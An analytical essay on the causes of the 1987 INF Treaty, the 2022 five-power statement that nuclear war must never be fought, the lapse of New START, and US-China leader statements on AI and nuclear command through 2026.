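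If Trachtenberg is right, decline explains a long period of Soviet caution, but the date of the INF Treaty becomes harder to explain. The same worried leadership deployed the SS-20 and rejected the zero option. The economy also got worse after 1987, so decline alone would explain a treaty in 1991 at least as well. Decline explains the timing better when combined with Gorbachev's reforms. Snyder (1988) linked Soviet acceptance of the zero option to Gorbachev's restructuring at home, which at least places the change in Soviet policy after 1985.

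### The Pershings and SDI

Another explanation is that Western military pressure worked. The argument is much stronger for the missiles in Europe than for SDI.

Soviet leaders feared the Pershing II, and only an agreement could remove it. This helps explain why the two governments abolished intermediate-range missiles before they cut strategic arms. It also helps explain why they failed to reach an agreement in 1983, when the United States was offering to trade missiles it had not yet deployed.

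But the Soviets first responded to the deployments by leaving the talks and deploying more missiles. The Soviet diplomat Dobrynin, whom Savranskaya and Blanton quote, wrote that "Reagan's belligerence backfired" because it made the Soviet side dig in for a long confrontation. The Pershings had also been in West Germany for more than three years when Gorbachev dropped the package. The missiles gave a Soviet leader a good reason to bargain, but he still had to decide to do so.

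SDI threatened the value of Soviet strategic missiles, so if it had forced Gorbachev into a deal, one would expect a deal on strategic arms first. Instead he signed the INF Treaty without getting any limit on SDI. The best argument for SDI is that it contributed indirectly, though not in the way Reagan's officials had in mind. The hope of stopping it helped bring Soviet negotiators back to Geneva in 1985 and probably led Gorbachev to make concessions at Reykjavik that he later kept.

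### New ideas and transnational scientists

Many scholars give more credit to ideas. In Brooks and Wohlforth's summary of this literature, a crisis discredits old policies, and people with new ones get a hearing. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) is one of the studies that trace these ideas to communities of experts who worked across borders. Velikhov and the American seismologists in Kazakhstan are a good example.

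The most important of the new ideas was "common security", which an international commission under the Swedish politician Olof Palme had promoted in the early 1980s. It held that neither superpower could be safe while the other felt threatened. Gorbachev officially endorsed a version of it at a party congress in February 1986. *Trust or verification?* (Wheeler, Baker and Considine, 2016) notes that before Reykjavik he told colleagues that the Americans would never accept proposals that weakened their security. Earlier Soviet negotiators had insisted on numerical equality, but a leader who thought this way could accept destroying more than twice as many missiles as the other side.

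Brooks and Wohlforth would answer that a richer Soviet Union would have had less use for such ideas. That is probably true, but Soviet leaders could have responded to economic trouble in more than one way. Viktor Grishin and Grigory Romanov, Gorbachev's closest rivals for the leadership in 1985, would have inherited the same economy, but Wheeler and colleagues point out that they would most likely have taken a more competitive line with the United States.

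This account explains the failure in 1983 well, because the idea of common security was available but no Soviet leader was receptive to it. The delay after 1985 is harder to explain. Savranskaya and Blanton cite the political scientist Janice Gross Stein, who found that Gorbachev learned from Soviet specialists, from meetings with foreign leaders and by trial and error. Learning takes time, but that would be consistent with a treaty at nearly any date after 1985.

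The scientists might have had a more specific influence by convincing Gorbachev that he could counter SDI cheaply and so did not need the package. But SDI barely figured in the Yakovlev memorandum that helped persuade him to drop the package. The scientists probably made the decision easier to accept but did not determine when he made it.

### Protest and allied politics

West European peace movements and the governments they opposed can both claim some credit for the treaty. Public unease was one reason NATO promised in 1979 to negotiate as well as deploy missiles, and the zero option reportedly came from Europe. Western leaders then told voters for years that they wanted it. When Gorbachev offered it, even Thatcher, who had never liked the idea, could not easily refuse. But the governments had deployed the missiles over the protesters' objections, and without those missiles Gorbachev would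 have had less reason to make the offer.

The obvious objection to crediting protest with the treaty is that the protesters failed to stop the deployments, which the West German parliament approved in November 1983. If protest had been the main cause, it should have worked that year. Protest may even have delayed a deal, since Soviet leaders had little reason to make concessions to prevent deployments that European voters might block anyway.

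Public opinion affected the timing in 1987, since Gorbachev dropped the package partly to soften the European reaction to renewed Soviet nuclear tests. But allied politics better explains why NATO accepted the offer than why Gorbachev made it.

### Trust between the leaders

Reagan liked to quote a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify". Wheeler and colleagues argue that verification itself requires some trust, though people often treat it as a substitute. In their view, a leader has to trust the other side somewhat before letting its inspectors in, because they might misuse what they see.

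Wheeler and colleagues define trust as accepting vulnerability in the belief that the other side will not exploit it. The belief can concern the other leader's intentions or his ability to keep his promises at home. They think that Gorbachev came to believe at Geneva and Reykjavik that Reagan's intentions were good, and that he would not otherwise have risked the concessions of 1987. Chernyaev recalled that after Reykjavik, Gorbachev never again spoke about Reagan in private as he had before.

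The Americans rarely matched Gorbachev's concessions, but they did not take advantage of them either. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, later said that the administration had made it a rule not to try to undermine the Soviet system, to keep negotiating on arms despite quarrels over spying or human rights, and not to gloat when the Soviets gave way.

This account fits the dates better than most. Greiner, in *The INF Treaty in Perspective*, also credits trust between the two men and describes how little trust existed in 1983. On 26 September that year, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and it took 17 minutes to establish that the system had malfunctioned. In November, a NATO exercise called Able Archer rehearsed the steps from conventional to nuclear war, and the Soviet Union put some nuclear-armed aircraft in East Germany on alert. Historians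 still disagree about how dangerous this was, but neither government was then inclined to invite inspectors.

Some scholars object that Gorbachev risked very little, because the Soviet Union kept thousands of other nuclear weapons. Wheeler and colleagues reply that decision-makers' perception of the risk is what matters, and that Soviet officers saw considerable risk. During the argument over the Stockholm inspections, Akhromeyev accused the Soviet negotiator Oleg Grinevsky of "state treason".

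This shows that the officers felt vulnerable, but not that Gorbachev did. He seems to have believed that nobody would attack the Soviet Union even if it disarmed. If so, he needed less trust to make a concession.

Some of the evidence also comes from memoirs. In 1996 Gorbachev called his April 1987 meeting with Shultz a "milestone", but at the time he was disappointed and accused the administration of "very real extortion". He was also not confident that Reagan could deliver a strategic arms treaty. Wheeler and colleagues count this uncertainty as a risk that Gorbachev accepted because he trusted Reagan, but Yakovlev had argued that Reagan's weakness was a reason to hurry.

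The evidence best supports a modest kind of trust. Gorbachev no longer expected Reagan to use a concession against him, though he could still think the Americans were greedy.

### How a concession builds trust

Reagan also needed some reason to trust Gorbachev. In 2000, the political scientist Andrew Kydd published a model of how one state can reassure another and applied it to Gorbachev.

In a simple version of the model, a state is either security-seeking or aggressive. If its partner cooperates, a security-seeking state would rather cooperate too, while an aggressive state would rather exploit the partner. Neither state knows which type the other is, so two security-seeking states may both arm out of fear. One of them can try to escape this by making a concession that leaves it somewhat exposed. If security-seeking states are more willing than aggressive ones to take that risk for the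 sake of cooperation, the other side can infer that the state is probably security-seeking, because an aggressive state would be unlikely to make the concession.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much difference this makes. Suppose, using invented figures, that an American official thinks there is a 30% chance that the Soviet Union is security-seeking. He also thinks that 90% of security-seeking states would make a certain concession, but only 20% of aggressive ones would.

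Imagine 1,000 states like this, of which 300 are security-seeking and 700 aggressive. The concession would come from 270 of the first group and 140 of the second. If the Soviet Union makes it, the chance that it is security-seeking is:

270 ÷ (270 + 140) ≈ 66%

Now suppose that the Soviet Union signs a sentence condemning nuclear war. Every security-seeking state would sign it, and so would 95% of aggressive ones, since signing costs almost nothing. That makes 300 and 665 signatures, and the official's belief barely moves:

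300 ÷ (300 + 665) ≈ 31%

With these figures, it would take about 30 such sentences to match the one concession, each providing independent evidence rather than repeating the others. A refusal to sign would be far more revealing, because in this example only an aggressive state would refuse.

The result depends heavily on how likely an aggressive state is to make the concession, and Americans disagreed about that throughout the 1980s. According to Wheeler and colleagues, hard-liners in Reagan's first administration thought the Soviets complied with treaties only to disguise their cheating elsewhere. If an aggressive state is just as likely to make a concession as a security-seeking one, the official's belief stays at 30% whether or not the Soviet Union makes it.

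Nixon and Kissinger's complaint about the conventional balance implied the more moderate claim that an aggressive Soviet Union might well have wanted the INF Treaty. If 60% of aggressive states would have signed, the treaty would raise the official's belief that the Soviet Union was not aggressive to only about 39%. On this reasoning, the inspections were better evidence of Soviet intentions than the missile cuts, because a government planning to cheat would be reluctant to admit inspectors.

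A concession can also leave a state so exposed that even a security-seeking government will not dare to make it. Some scholars therefore doubt that rivals can reassure each other at all. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for it. The participants were not risking their country's survival, so the results are better evidence about the model's logic than about Soviet and American leaders.

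Kydd's model fits the order of events. Gorbachev conceded little with his abolition plan of January 1986, and it brought no agreement. He conceded more when he accepted inspectors at Stockholm and offered a separate INF agreement, and the treaty followed. But the model does not explain why the Soviet Union came to have a leader willing to make these concessions.

### The cost of being inspected

Inspection deals with mistrust more directly. If one government can see that the other is complying, it doesn't need to know much about the other's intentions. Yet rivals seldom agree to limit their arms and inspect each other regularly, even though arms races waste money on both sides. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) tries to explain why.

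Coe and Vaynman's answer is what they call the transparency–security trade-off. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns where its defences are weak. The inspected state must reveal enough to prove it is complying, but not so much that its rival would do better to attack or build up its own forces.

In their model, a state that cheats has some chance of completing its secret weapon in each period, which they write as λ. If it succeeds, everyone finds out. If it fails, the other side detects the attempt with probability τ. The chance that cheating comes to light in a given period is therefore:

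λ + τ(1 − λ)

More access for inspectors raises τ and makes cheating less attractive, but it also raises what the inspecting state could gain by attacking or arming. A deal with inspections is possible only if some level of access is both enough to deter cheating and safe to grant. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat.

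Several cases support them. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not aircraft or armies. Limits on those would have required inspections, and British officials feared that inspectors would discover what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". In the 1990s Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors in Iraq partly because what they learned about his palaces and bodyguards could have helped the United States overthrow him. American officials took this as a sign that he was hiding weapons. SALT I, the 1972 agreement on strategic missiles, avoided the problem because each side could count the other's launchers by satellite.

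Satellites could not reliably count mobile missiles, so the INF Treaty needed inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that both governments considered inspections too dangerous in the first round of talks and safe enough in the second. The evidence for this is quite good on the Soviet side. In an appendix, they describe an August 1986 Politburo meeting at which Akhromeyev warned that foreign inspectors in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning the disorganised state of Soviet divisions. Grinevsky answered that Soviet inspectors would learn useful things about American forces. The political leaders overruled Akhromeyev because they had decided that inspections would embarrass the army but not endanger the country. Shevardnadze later wrote that Soviet opposition to inspections had been "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies".

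American officials grew more worried as inspections became more likely. They nicknamed the demand for inspections at any site the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because in theory it would have let Soviet inspectors into the factory that made the breakfast cereal. The CIA recommended dropping on-site inspection altogether. Glitman, the chief negotiator, wrote that the closer a government tries to get to complete certainty, the more it has to expose its own secrets.

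Coe and Vaynman's account is weaker on the failure of the talks in 1983. They date the American demand for inspections anywhere and at any time to the first round of talks, but American negotiators presented it in March 1987, the same month as the newspaper article that Coe and Vaynman cite for it. The earlier talks broke down over which weapons to count and whether NATO could deploy any missiles, so a better inspection plan would not have saved them. The trade-off does explain why the Americans narrowed their demands in the summer of 1987 and why the final treaty's inspections covered only declared sites.

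The INF Treaty also complicates one of the model's predictions. Coe and Vaynman expect a complete ban on nuclear weapons to need closer monitoring than a limit of 100 weapons, because a few hidden weapons would matter more if nobody else had any. But a complete ban on intermediate-range missiles made inspection easier. The difference is probably that both countries kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so a few hidden SS-20s would not have changed the balance much and inspectors did not have to find every one.

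Coe and Vaynman suggest that better sensors, more open societies and trusted third-party inspectors could all ease the trade-off. The trade-off gets worse when a weapon is small, quick to build, close to other military secrets or hard to tell from civilian equipment. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) add that almost all technology has both military and civilian uses, and that governments do not want to limit the valuable civilian ones. INF negotiators mostly avoided this problem because missiles like the SS-20 had no civilian use.

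### Candidate conditions

Several of these accounts can be right at once, because they explain different decisions. The same two leaders oversaw the slower strategic arms talks, with the same Soviet economy, new ideas and whatever trust they had built. Those influences may have been necessary for the INF Treaty, but they cannot explain why it came before a strategic arms treaty. The INF talks differed mainly because Gorbachev could separate intermediate-range missiles from SDI, he badly wanted the Pershings gone, and a complete ban was easier to inspect than a limit.

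Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) suggests another condition, finding that successful agreements have served several purposes at once, including disarmament, stability and military advantage. The INF Treaty did this unusually well. Gorbachev could present it as a step towards abolishing nuclear weapons, and it removed a missile he feared, while Reagan got the Soviets to make the larger cuts.

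One treaty cannot show which conditions were necessary, so the following are only candidates:

| Condition | Accounts that support it |
|---|---|
| At least one leader has strong reasons to abandon the existing policy | Economic decline; new ideas |
| Each side has something that the other wants removed | Western military pressure; Maurer's multiple purposes |
| Negotiators can separate the subject from the hardest dispute | The comparison with strategic arms; in part, the scientists' advice on SDI |
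| A specific proposal already exists, and allies and voters will accept it | Protest and allied politics |
| At least one side makes concessions that an aggressive state would be unlikely to make | Kydd's model; trust between leaders |
| The other side does not exploit those concessions | Trust between leaders |
| Inspectors can confirm compliance without exposing too many other secrets | The transparency–security trade-off |

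## The five-power statement of January 2022

On 3 January 2022 the leaders of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly affirmed for the first time that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's words, but their statement proposed no negotiations. Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later, and by the end of 2026 no treaty limited how many nuclear weapons any of the five could have.

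### The sentence returns

US president Joe Biden and Russian president Vladimir Putin revived the sentence in Geneva on 16 June 2021, in the White House's *U.S.-Russia Presidential Joint Statement on Strategic Stability* (2021). The three-paragraph statement also promised a "Strategic Stability Dialogue" to prepare for future arms control. New START, a 2010 treaty, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, and the two presidents had extended it for five years in February, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control After the Biden-Putin Summit* (2021). The treaty did not allow a second extension, so the two countries had until February 2026 to negotiate a replacement.

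The two governments wanted different things from the dialogue. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Agree to Strategic Stability Dialogue* reported that Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, wanted to discuss what would follow New START. Russian officials wanted to include missile defences, as their Soviet predecessors had. But officials met in July and September and set up two working groups, so by the end of 2021 the two countries had a forum for discussing their disagreements.

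Russia then took the sentence to the other nuclear powers. *Nuclear war to prevent, arms race to avoid* (2022), from the Russian think tank PIR Center, says Russia initiated the five-power statement. Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, had said after Geneva that he hoped all five would adopt something similar, and China and Russia reaffirmed the sentence together on 28 June. China also claimed credit. Liu's *China leads in five-state joint statement on preventing nuclear war, arms race* (2022), in the state-run Global Times, quotes a Chinese vice foreign minister saying China had played a "powerful leading role" and had pushed for a line about not aiming nuclear weapons at one another. France was coordinating the group's work at the time. These claims could all be true, but no drafts are public to show who wrote what, as Linhard's folder partly does for 1985.

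Britain and France had more reason to hesitate. Both rely on the possibility that they would use nuclear weapons first in a desperate war, and a statement that nuclear war must never be fought might make that threat less believable. Common Dreams (2022) called their agreement a major development and said the Stockholm Initiative, a group of non-nuclear states, had probably influenced it. Gittings (2022), in *Joint Statement of the Leaders of the Five Nuclear-Weapon States*, noted that the five foreign ministers had issued a shorter and more cautious statement two years earlier. The long communiqué that officials from the five states issued in Paris in December 2021 still did not include the sentence that nuclear war must never be fought.

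The January text adds that nuclear weapons "should serve defensive purposes, deter aggression, and prevent war". This probably made it easier for governments that rely on deterrence to sign. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, argued soon afterwards that a government contradicts itself if it renounces nuclear war but reserves the right to use nuclear weapons first. Of the five, only China has promised not to use them first. The usual reply is that the threat of first use prevents nuclear war. The statement allowed governments to hold either view.

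### Written for a conference

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises only these five countries as nuclear-weapon states. The other parties, more than 180 countries, have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, Article VI obliges every party to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament. The parties normally hold a review conference every five years, where governments without nuclear weapons complain that the five are not meeting this obligation.

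The five planned to present their statement at the tenth conference, which the pandemic had delayed from 2020 to January 2022. When the organisers postponed the conference again, the five published the statement anyway. SIPRI thought one motive was to placate critics, who had grown more impatient. By then 59 states had joined a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, according to Militär Aktuell's *Nuclear powers speak out against nuclear wars*.

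The five already had a regular forum, which diplomats call the P5 process. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) collects the forum's documents. Since 2009 officials have met to compare nuclear doctrines, discuss verification and prepare for review conferences. In 2011 they set up a working group to write a glossary of nuclear terms, and ten years later in Paris they endorsed its second edition. They also discussed a ban on producing the material for warheads, but only reiterated their support for negotiating one. None of the five areas of work they had agreed on in 2019 was about reducing their arsenals.

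### The texts of 1985 and 2022

The comparison below uses the full Geneva statement from the Reagan Library and the 2022 text in the James Martin Center's collection.

| Subject | Geneva statement, 1985 | Five-power statement, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Cannot be won and must never be fought | Same words |
| Other wars | Importance of preventing any war between the two, "whether nuclear or conventional" | Avoiding war between nuclear-weapon states is among their "foremost responsibilities" |
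| Arms competition | Neither side will seek military superiority | They will seek diplomatic ways to prevent an arms race |
| Named weapons | Intermediate-range missiles; chemical weapons | None |
| Numerical aim | 50% reductions in nuclear arms, "appropriately applied" | None |
| Verification | Effective measures to be agreed during the negotiations | No promise of its own; quotes Article VI on "strict and effective international control" |
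| Negotiating forum | The nuclear and space talks in Geneva, to be accelerated | None named; "bilateral and multilateral diplomatic approaches" |
| Next meeting | Visits by each leader; regular meetings of foreign ministers | None |
| Article VI of the NPT | Reaffirmed | Reaffirmed and quoted |
| Targeting | Not mentioned | None of their weapons are targeted at each other or any other state |

The line on targeting is the most specific part of the 2022 statement, but the five had said it before, and it has little practical value. Outsiders cannot check where a missile is aimed, and crews can load new targets within minutes.

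SIPRI said at the time that the 2022 statement contained no concrete commitments, whereas the 1985 statement was full of them. It expected less from the 2022 statement for that reason, and because the five powers had no talks under way like the nuclear negotiations Reagan and Gorbachev had just begun.

The number of parties also made a concrete text harder to write. In early 2022 the United States and Russia each had more than 5,000 warheads, counting retired ones, while China had about 350, France 290 and Britain 225. A 50% cut for everyone would have preserved the American and Russian lead. An equal ceiling at China's level would have required those two to give up more than nine-tenths of their warheads, and a higher ceiling would have encouraged the others to build more. The drafters of 1985 disagreed over what the 50% cut applied to, but they were dealing with only two arsenals, of roughly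 similar size. So the vagueness of the 2022 text is only weak evidence that any one of the five was unwilling to negotiate.

The New Agenda Coalition, a group of governments without nuclear weapons that campaigns for disarmament within the NPT, called the sentence "an important signal" on 25 January but asked for concrete action. It also objected to the promise to create a security environment "more conducive to progress on disarmament", because this implied that an unconditional legal duty depended on security conditions. Global Issues' *On Nuclear Weapons, Actions Belie Reassuring Words* (2022) suggested a more useful commitment, in which Russia and the United States would agree to finish negotiating further cuts and limits on missile defences by 2025, and the other three powers would join arms control talks by the same year.

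### The invasion of Ukraine

Russia had massed around 100,000 troops near Ukraine when Putin endorsed the statement. When he announced the invasion on 24 February, he warned that anyone who got in Russia's way would face consequences "such as you have never seen in your entire history". Three days later he ordered Russia's nuclear forces onto higher alert. In September, while mobilising reservists, he said that Russia would use all the means at its disposal to defend its territory and that this was "not a bluff".

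Putin seems to have wanted to keep NATO out of a war he had started. That purpose is hard to call defensive, though a Russian diplomat could answer that his threats deterred NATO from attacking Russia. The five had not defined "defensive" or "aggression", just as nobody in Geneva had defined "superiority".

The United States broke off the Strategic Stability Dialogue after the invasion. The review conference finally met in August 2022 and failed when Russia blocked the final document (Lederer, Associated Press, 2026). Russia objected to passages about the Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in Ukraine. The five had written their statement for this conference, but it did not prevent the failure.

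### The end of New START

New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons. It let each side carry out up to 18 on-site inspections a year, but the two governments suspended these in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to resume them, saying Western sanctions made it hard for its inspectors to travel. On 21 February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits but stopped exchanging data, and the United States later withheld most of its own data.

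Putin also said that before Russia returned to the treaty, it would need to know how Britain's and France's arsenals would count. Soviet negotiators had raised the same problem in 1981, and Gorbachev had dropped it at Reykjavik. In June 2023 Sullivan offered to discuss nuclear arms separately from other disputes. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, rejected the offer in January 2024, saying Russia could not separate arms control from Western policy on Ukraine. This was in effect a new package, and it was harder to separate than Gorbachev's because it linked nuclear weapons to a war in progress.

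In September 2025 Putin offered to respect New START's main limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. The offer did not include inspections or data exchanges, so each side would have had to rely on national technical means. President Donald Trump turned the offer down, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) blames Trump for making no attempt to negotiate a successor. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, says the war in Ukraine and American worries about China's growing arsenal were both important obstacles to an extension.

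American officials had a serious reason for wanting something different, since a limit designed to match one rival may be too low if there are two. But Trump gave up the existing limits without any agreement to include China, and it is hard to see how that gave China a reason to negotiate.

### China's build-up

The day after the five-power statement, Fu Cong, the head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, denied that China was dramatically expanding its nuclear forces. Two months earlier, the Pentagon had predicted that China would have at least 1,000 warheads by 2030. Pentagon estimates put the stockpile in the low 200s in 2020 and at more than 600 by mid-2024. China has never published a figure, so outsiders rely heavily on satellite photographs and American intelligence. The photographs show several hundred new missile silos, which Fu's denial does not explain. In July 2026 China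 tested a missile over the Pacific, only its third such test, according to Perry World House.

Chinese and American officials discussed arms control in Washington in November 2023, for the first time in almost five years. On 17 July 2024 China's foreign ministry announced that it had halted the talks because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan. So China, like Russia, had tied nuclear talks to its most serious dispute with the United States.

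China also refuses three-way negotiations on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. This is a reasonable objection to equal percentage cuts, but a less reasonable one to exchanging data or giving notice of missile launches, since neither requires equal arsenals.

The other signatories have been investing in nuclear weapons too. French president Emmanuel Macron announced in March 2026 that France would enlarge its arsenal. Trump's Golden Dome programme revives Reagan's hope of defending the whole United States against missiles, and it gives Russian and Chinese planners much the same worry that SDI gave Soviet ones.

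### Who has repeated the sentence?

Officials from the five kept meeting during the war in Ukraine. They met in Riyadh in February 2024 and in Dubai that December, where they discussed nuclear doctrines two weeks after Russia loosened its rules on nuclear use. Britain took over the chair in September 2025 and had held two meetings by the end of the year. But the James Martin Center's collection contains no joint statement by the five after January 2022, only accounts by individual governments. The collection may be incomplete, but it is unlikely to omit a joint reaffirmation of the sentence.

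The five came close to repeating their January statement in two larger groups. In November 2022 the G20, which includes all five, declared in Bali that "the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons is inadmissible". This goes further than the January sentence that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", because it also rules out threats.

The second occasion was the NPT review conference in New York, from 27 April to 22 May 2026. The chairman repeatedly cut the draft to find a text every government could accept. According to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*, by the fourth revision he had weakened the disarmament section more than any other but kept the nuclear-war sentence. Flatoff and Kimball's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the conference could not agree even on this eight-page version.

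The main dispute was between the United States and Iran over Iran's nuclear programme. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also each failed over a single regional dispute. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) concludes that a conference requiring consensus should not try to judge ongoing wars. The next review conference is due in 2031.

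Three of the five powers later repeated the sentence, without Britain and France. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Chinese president Xi Jinping met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen and issued a four-point declaration, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026). The first three points concern reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirm the sentence and say that their countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and preventing proliferation.

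Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, dismisses the three leaders' declaration as a recycled vow. It is weaker than the 2022 text in that it mentions neither disarmament nor Article VI, but it does promise a specific dialogue among three named countries. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted that the leaders set no date for the dialogue and announced no arms control talks. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

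By early December no negotiations on nuclear reductions had begun. In August a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) that Russia saw no point in making further proposals without a dialogue with the United States. By late September the Kremlin was more encouraging. In *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, DeCamp (2026) quotes the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, as saying that a replacement for New START would need long and meticulous work by experts. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the American ambassador to NATO said that a new treaty including all the nuclear powers was possible, the news agency RIA Novosti (2026) reported. Such a treaty would be far harder to negotiate than the two-country treaty that had just lapsed.

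### Failure, gesture or norm?

The statement's full title promised "Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races". No nuclear war has happened, but the arms competition has grown worse, as some critics expected. Knox (2022), in *UN Security Council Members Pledge to Avoid Nuclear War*, found the pledge more ominous than reassuring because tension over Ukraine was already rising.

The invasion makes it difficult to say how much the wording mattered. If Russia had not attacked, the working groups set up in 2021 might have produced a successor to New START, and people might now credit the sentence with "paving the way" for it. War does not always stop arms control. Soviet troops were fighting in Afghanistan throughout the INF negotiations, against rebels the United States was arming. But that war was already six years old when Reagan and Gorbachev met, and Gorbachev wanted to get out of it,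 whereas Putin invaded Ukraine seven weeks after endorsing the statement.

A second view is that the five never meant to begin a negotiation, so it is unfair to say that they failed at one. The statement's timing, its lack of any forum for talks, and the modest agenda of the five's earlier meetings all support this view. In *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on P5 Statement*, Moniz and Nunn (2022) hoped that the statement would be a foundation for new efforts, and said that leaders now had to instruct their governments. None of the five is known to have done so. Ryabkov and his colleagues may have hoped for more, since Russia was about to open talks with the United States and NATO on its demands for security guarantees, but those demands were mainly about NATO's expansion and its forces in Eastern Europe. This second view seems to explain the text best, though it leaves open whether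 such a statement can still be useful.

A third view is that the statement gave governments a standard to cite against nuclear threats. For example, France's report to the 2022 review conference, published by the United Nations, condemned the use of nuclear rhetoric for intimidation and recalled France's commitment to the January statement. In November 2022, according to the White House, Biden and Xi agreed that nuclear war should never be fought and opposed the use or threat of nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Andrey Baklitskiy, a consultant quoted by PIR Center, had made a modest case for the sentence in advance, arguing that it was banal for the five to say it but would be worrying if they could not.

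It is not known whether any of this restrained Putin. William Burns, then CIA director, said in December 2022 that the concerns raised by Xi and by Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, were affecting Russia. If he was right, international disapproval mattered, but Modi was able to object without having signed the five-power statement. On 2 November 2022, six weeks after Putin's "not a bluff" speech, Russia's foreign ministry also cited the statement, reaffirming it and accusing the other nuclear powers of risking a direct conflict.

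## US–China leader-level statements on AI, 2023–2026

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later this was still the only restriction on AI known to appear in both governments' accounts of what their leaders had agreed, and the leaders' other agreements on AI were mostly to hold talks.

US and Chinese leaders did not issue a joint text on AI like the statement Reagan and Gorbachev issued in Geneva. Each government published its own account of each meeting, so the firmest commitments are those that appear in both. None of the commitments below includes a numerical limit or a way to check compliance.

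| Occasion | What the two sides agreed on AI | What it restricts | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | To hold government talks on AI | Nothing | Talks, with no date |
| Geneva, May 2024 (officials only) | Nothing; they exchanged views | Nothing | None announced |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Handing that decision to a machine | None announced |
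| Beijing, May 2026 | To give AI a place in wider talks | Nothing | Xi's visit to Washington in the autumn |
| Washington, September 2026 | To hold an AI dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents | Nothing | Another round in November 2026 |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans should be involved in major military actions, according to the US treasury secretary alone | Fully autonomous major military actions | A general action plan, with no date |

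### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. Both governments said only that officials would hold talks on AI. A few days earlier, the South China Morning Post had reported that the two leaders would promise to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads, but they announced no such promise.

The US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, both technology specialists, led the American team. Yang Tao, the head of North American affairs at China's foreign ministry, led the Chinese team. Each side explained how it saw the risks of AI. The Americans then complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides set no date for another round and had not held one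 when Biden left office.

Biden and Xi made more progress at their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also said that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The Chinese foreign ministry published nearly the same words, so both leaders clearly accepted them.

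The promise probably required neither side to give up much. The United States had already adopted the rule in its 2022 nuclear policy review, and in May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, had publicly urged China and Russia to make the same commitment. Nobody had produced evidence that China planned to let a computer launch its missiles. Still, American officials now had the statement they had wanted from a Chinese leader.

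The wording covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the warning systems and analysis on which a leader would base it. If an AI system gave a false alarm like the Soviet one of September 1983, and a president believed it and launched missiles in response, a human would still have made the decision.

Xi and Trump met only once in 2025, in South Korea. The meeting produced the trade deal that the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025).

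### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. He and Xi agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). The leaders applied the phrase to the whole relationship, including trade, although it sounds like a term from arms control.

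Trump and Xi seem to have agreed on little more about AI than further discussion. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of comments by specialists, called the promise of the newly announced dialogue channels "uncertain". A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai was more hopeful and credited the meeting with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks.

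Reuters reported on 21 July that the two governments were planning an official AI dialogue, the first under Trump. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators thought the Americans wanted the talks because they feared losing the AI race. They also expected Washington to tighten controls on Chinese AI development, which it did in November.

### Washington, September 2026

The two governments did most of their work on AI before Xi arrived. On Sunday 20 September, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York for talks on trade and AI, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) also described AI discussions alongside trade consultations.

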